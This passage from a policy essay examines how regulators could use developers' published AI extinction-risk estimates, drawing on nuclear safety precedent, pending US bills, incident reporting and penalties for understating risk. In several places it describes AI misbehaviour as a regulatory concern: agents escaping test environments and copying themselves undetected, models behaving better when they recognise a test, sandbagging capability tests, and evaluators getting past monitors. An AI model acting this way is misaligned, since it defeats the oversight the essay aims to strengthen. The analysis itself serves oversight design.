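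The administration has tried to weaken the states' laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute. EPIC argues that the president and the Commission lack the power to override state law.

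The bill in Congress most likely to override state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). That ban would almost certainly cover a requirement to publish extinction-risk estimates, which only Congress could then impose.

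On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed an outline under which federal law would instead set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Their majorities, 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

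The technology industry wants one national standard. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That concern applies less to these laws, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million and the three states use nearly the same definitions. It would become more serious if each state required a different kind of probability. For example, one state might ask for the probability of extinction within ten years and another for the probability of 50 deaths within one year.

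A federal minimum would also leave courts or officials to decide which state laws are "more protective". A law that required developers to publish a probability might be hard to classify, because a developer could argue that an unreliable number misleads people more than a careful description does.

Trahan's new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues. No current law addresses that danger by name, although a model's help in building its successor was by far the largest risk in the invented form in the last section.

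## How a regulator could use a published probability

Suppose a law required developers to publish an extinction-risk estimate for each new model. A regulator could block the release of any model whose estimate was above a limit, send inspectors when an estimate was high, weigh the estimate alongside other evidence, or keep it on file and compare it with what the developer later did. These uses require very different degrees of accuracy.

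### How accurate the number has to be

A regulator needs the most precise estimates if it uses them to block releases above a risk limit. Suppose the limit is 10 in a million, and a developer's 90% range runs from a tenth of its median estimate to ten times the median. A regulator that wants to be 95% sure the risk is below the limit can approve the model only if the median is 1 in a million or less. If the range runs from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, the median has to be 0.1 in a million or less. A developer might then find it easier to get approval by claiming a narrower range than by making its model safer.

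An estimate that only triggers an inspection doesn't need to be very accurate, because a false alarm takes up only a few weeks of the inspectors' time. If every developer's estimate is ten times too low, a regulator that inspects the five models with the highest estimates out of 30 will still pick the five riskiest. It will miss some if careless developers underestimate by more than careful ones do, so it should also inspect a few models at random.

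A regulator could also weigh the estimate alongside capability tests and the developer's security and past conduct. The estimate probably has to be right to within about a factor of ten to be useful here, because a vaguer one would seldom change the decision.

A regulator can use the estimate as a record of what the developer claimed, and for that it only has to be honest and specific. If a developer's calculation assumes that its monitors cover all internal use, and an inspector later finds that they miss a fifth of it, the developer has broken its word even if nobody was harmed and nobody knows the true risk. California's SB 53 already takes this approach to developers' safety practices. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design those practices and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify the claims.

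### What American nuclear regulators did with their number

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team used event trees and fault trees to calculate the risk from two American reactors. One tree started with a broken cooling pipe and branched on whether the plant had electric power, whether the emergency cooling worked, and whether the containment building held. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought its accident probabilities might be off by a factor of five either way. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

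The study drew heavy criticism, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the Lewis group reported that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their margins of error. There was little data on some failures, and Rasmussen's team had trouble accounting for single causes that disable several safeguards at once. This had recently happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to some cables, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment.

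The Lewis group still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, for example to decide where to send inspectors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had warned of this kind of accident, finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most.

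The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal limited the added risk to 1 in 2 million a year. A plant that missed a goal did not automatically lose its licence. If a regulator applied the first goal to AI, everyone on Earth would count as a neighbour, so a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction each year would be allowed, or 4,100 expected deaths a year.

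Deaths near a plant depend on the wind and on how fast people leave, so the NRC also adopted guides for earlier events that are easier to estimate. The chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. In 1998 the NRC explained how it would apply the core-damage guide to proposed plant modifications. It would generally consider a change that added less than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. If the increase was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner also had to show that the plant's total was below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. Owners also had to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection.

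An AI regulator could likewise set a guide for an event that would come well before extinction, such as a model operating outside its developer's control for more than an hour.

### Checking estimates against near misses

Operators regularly test a reactor's emergency diesel generators, pumps and valves, which shows how often each kind of equipment fails. Engineers use these test records to estimate many of the probabilities in the reactor's fault tree.

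After the Lewis review, the NRC also began to analyse "precursors", events that took a plant part of the way to core damage. Analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the chance of core damage over the previous year at about 6 in 1,000. The first large study of precursors, published in 1982, implied that core damage had been at least 30 times as likely in the 1970s as Rasmussen's team had estimated, though the industry thought that estimate far too high.

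Real accidents also allow a rough check of the 1975 estimate. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with major core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The estimate therefore looks somewhat low, although most of these reactors differed from the two that the team studied.

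Regulators could analyse AI incidents in the same way. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment. Inspectors judge that there was a 1 in 5 chance that nobody would notice for a week and, if nobody did, a 1 in 50 chance that the agent would make copies of itself that nobody could find. The incident would count as 1/250 of a lasting loss of control. Ten such incidents a year would imply a risk of about 4% a year, and a developer that had estimated 1 in 10,000 would need to explain the difference.

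That calculation requires developers to report their near misses. The European Union requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be partly to blame. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. It also criticises a proposed federal AI framework for relying on measurements of loss of control that don't exist yet, and for having the government develop them with the companies it would measure.

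Even complete reports would be less useful than the nuclear records. Engineers can pool decades of data on similar generators, but developers replace their models every few months, and models can behave better when they recognise a test. Incident data could improve estimates of how often models escape and how quickly people notice, but they would do much less to help estimate whether an escaped model could kill everyone.

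### Whether the number should decide releases

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, and that developers then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately define the acceptable level of risk, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable.

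A regulator might decide that no model may carry more than a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing human extinction. Specialists could use a risk model to work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit, and might conclude that this happens once a model can copy itself to outside computers in 10% of attempts. The regulator would set the capability threshold at 5% to leave a margin. A developer could then release a model that scored 2%, but would need stronger safeguards before releasing one that scored 7%.

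With an ability threshold, specialists make the difficult risk estimate once, before any particular launch depends on it, and outsiders can repeat the test. But if the specialists misjudge how ability relates to risk, every model that scores below the threshold could be too dangerous. The threshold could also become outdated when somebody finds a new way to misuse a model, and a model could stay below it by deliberately doing badly on the test.

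Stuart Russell and Olle Häggström argue instead that developers must show the risk is small before they release anything. Enforcing Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million today would stop nearly all frontier releases, because no available method can show that a capable model meets it. Supporters of the limit can reply that a company has no right to sell a product it can't show is safe, and that a firm limit would give companies a reason to develop better methods.

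The nuclear precedent favours Koessler and colleagues' approach, because the NRC always combined its risk estimates with engineering rules. However, regulators could tolerate a rough method for reactors because even the worst accident would leave nearly everyone alive, so they could learn from it and correct the method. That reason is much weaker when the risk is extinction.

### Adding up every developer's risk

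A developer needs to know the risk from its own model, but a regulator also has to know the total. Suppose five developers each make six releases a year, and each release carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction from a year's releases is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30 ≈ 0.3%,

and from ten years' releases it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 ≈ 3%.

Each developer sees only its own share of the risk, about 0.06% a year. At that rate, the five developers together would cause 246 million expected deaths over the decade, even though every release met the same apparently strict limit.

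If each release really carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, assuming the risks are independent gives nearly the highest possible total, because the total can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 3%. The total would be lower if the same circumstances made many of the models fatal. Shared mistakes in the estimates are more worrying. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test and the true risk of every release is 1 in 1,000, the ten-year total is about 26%.

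To keep the total risk over ten years below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to limit the average risk per release to about 1 in 3 million. It would also have to decide how to divide the allowed risk. Equal shares for each release would reward a company that split one launch into several, while equal shares for each company would shrink everyone's share whenever a new company appeared. Models that a developer uses only internally and foreign models that the regulator cannot control would also need part of the total.

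Nuclear regulation has the same problem. With about 95 reactors in the United States, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year at each would mean nearly a 1% chance every year of core damage at one or more of them. The country could survive such an accident and tighten its rules afterwards.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. It could not suspend the model on its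 own, and no other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. These causes do not include a model's help in building a dangerous successor.

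Anthropic confirmed the main aims of its draft AI safety bill to Bloomberg and said it had been advocating the underlying proposals since June (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that those proposals covered only companies that make very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That would probably prevent a state from requiring developers to publish an extinction-risk estimate.

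#### Whether a 1 in 10,000 risk can be "imminent"

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. A judge who took "imminent" to mean that the deaths must be likely to happen soon would have to allow the release. The same judge could stop a model with a 90% chance of killing 60 people next week, even though its expected death toll is 54, compared with 820,000 for the first model.

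A judge might instead ask whether the danger already exists. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court said that a danger is imminent only if the threat is present now, although its effects may come later. On that reading, the threat from an AI model could be imminent as soon as people start using it, even if it would take years to kill anyone. But that law covers waste that "may present" a danger, whereas Anthropic's draft reportedly applies only to a model that poses one. The government would also have to persuade the judge that a 1 in 10,000 chance is large enough to count, and the reports mention no minimum probability.

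A low extinction estimate could conceivably meet the test, but a developer's lawyers would find it easier to argue that it does not. The department would have a stronger case if it showed that the same model had, say, a one-in-three chance of causing a billion-dollar cyberattack within weeks. Congress could avoid this problem by making a stated probability of extinction over a model's period of use a separate ground for blocking it.

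#### Criticism of the draft

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. That House bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could act faster than under Anthropic's draft, but the word "imminent" would create the same difficulty for a low-probability estimate. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the longer draft on which the FRONTIER Act is based the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws.

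Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objected to the narrow grounds for halting a model and to letting developers pay their evaluators. The draft bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but if developers can choose their evaluators, they may still not rehire one that reports an imminent risk.

Sending the decision to a judge could protect a developer from a hostile administration. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since CNA reports that Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge can also issue a temporary order within hours. But the process starts only after an evaluator has finished an assessment, and an escaped model could copy itself long before then.

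### Khanna's certificates and the Senate talks

In a post on 10 September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft (Khanna, 2026). He wants developers to have a model's containment certified before release, and to face criminal penalties if they release it without a certificate. The post attributed the 10% extinction estimate to the researcher who had resigned, but the estimate came from Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic.

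Two days later, Khanna publicly asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom), as ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. The answer might help voters decide how seriously to take the danger, but an agency couldn't use it to decide whether to certify a particular model. For that, the agency would need to know how likely the model's containment is to fail, a probability it could use the way nuclear regulators use core damage frequency.

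Khanna later described a fuller bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, to CNBC. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new agency would license both training and deployment, and that independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to it. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved. The bill would therefore address the danger Anthropic's list leaves out. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring still described the bill as planned.

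In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The mid-September version would have required developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and allowed companies to challenge a decision in federal court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An extinction-risk estimate could be part of that proof. It would also give the secretary grounds to ask why a developer had skipped an inexpensive safeguard that would have halved the risk.

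The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the November election, he said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could get into final legislation.

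People disagree about who should set the standard. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. If developers set their own limits, a company could publish an honest estimate of 1 in 1,000 and then declare that level acceptable.

### Stopping developers from reporting low numbers

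The more a regulator relies on a developer's estimate, the more the developer gains by reporting a low one. A developer has little reason to understate an estimate that is only kept on file, but if a high estimate can block a release, a low one may be worth billions of dollars. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A company with commitments that large can badly need to sell its next model.

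#### Independent estimates

The regulator should therefore get a second estimate from someone the developer neither chooses nor pays. It could assign the evaluators itself and fund them with a fee charged to every developer. The NRC maintains its own risk models of American reactors, so it doesn't have to rely on the owners' calculations, and it stations inspectors at the plants. Khanna's embedded auditors would have a similar role. The regulator should investigate any large gap between the two estimates.

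Suppose a developer reports an extinction risk of 2 in a million and the independent team estimates 200 in a million. Honest experts can easily disagree that much, so the developer may not have lied. But the regulator can compare the probabilities each team gave for each step and find the step responsible for the difference. For example, the developer might put the chance of a monitoring failure at 1%, while the independent team puts it at 100% because the team got past the monitors whenever it tried. Further tests could resolve that disagreement.

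#### Penalties

A fine deters a developer from publishing a false estimate only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from lying. Suppose an honest estimate would delay a release and cost the developer $5 billion, and there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover a false one. The fine would then have to exceed $50 billion, far more than the $1 million to $3 million in the state laws. No realistic fine would be that large, but better detection could still deter lying, because raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the necessary fine to $10 billion.

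A regulator can also punish a false estimate by withdrawing permission to use the model, prosecuting the executives who approved it, or imposing daily fines. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, proposes fines of up to $20 million for each day a company defies an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Over ninety days, that would be up to $1.8 billion. The bill's definitions include only systems offered to third parties and exclude incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

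A regulator should penalize developers for concealing a risk, but never for reporting a high one. A developer that finds a mistake and raises its estimate may have to stop using the model, but the regulator shouldn't also fine it if the earlier estimate was honest. A fine would give its staff a reason not to look for mistakes.

#### Staff who disagree

Employees are most likely to know that a published estimate is lower than what the company privately believes. A federal law already protects nuclear workers from retaliation when they raise safety concerns. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create federal protections for AI workers, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup session, where members would amend it and vote on it.

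Employees need protection from dismissal and a way to be heard without making a public accusation. Staff who work on the risk assessment could each send an estimate directly to the regulator before the developer publishes its own. If the official figure were 10 in a million and a fifth of the staff gave estimates above 1,000 in a million, the regulator could interview them and delay the release until it understood why their estimates were higher. The law should also void any contract that lets a company take back an employee's shares for giving an honest estimate.
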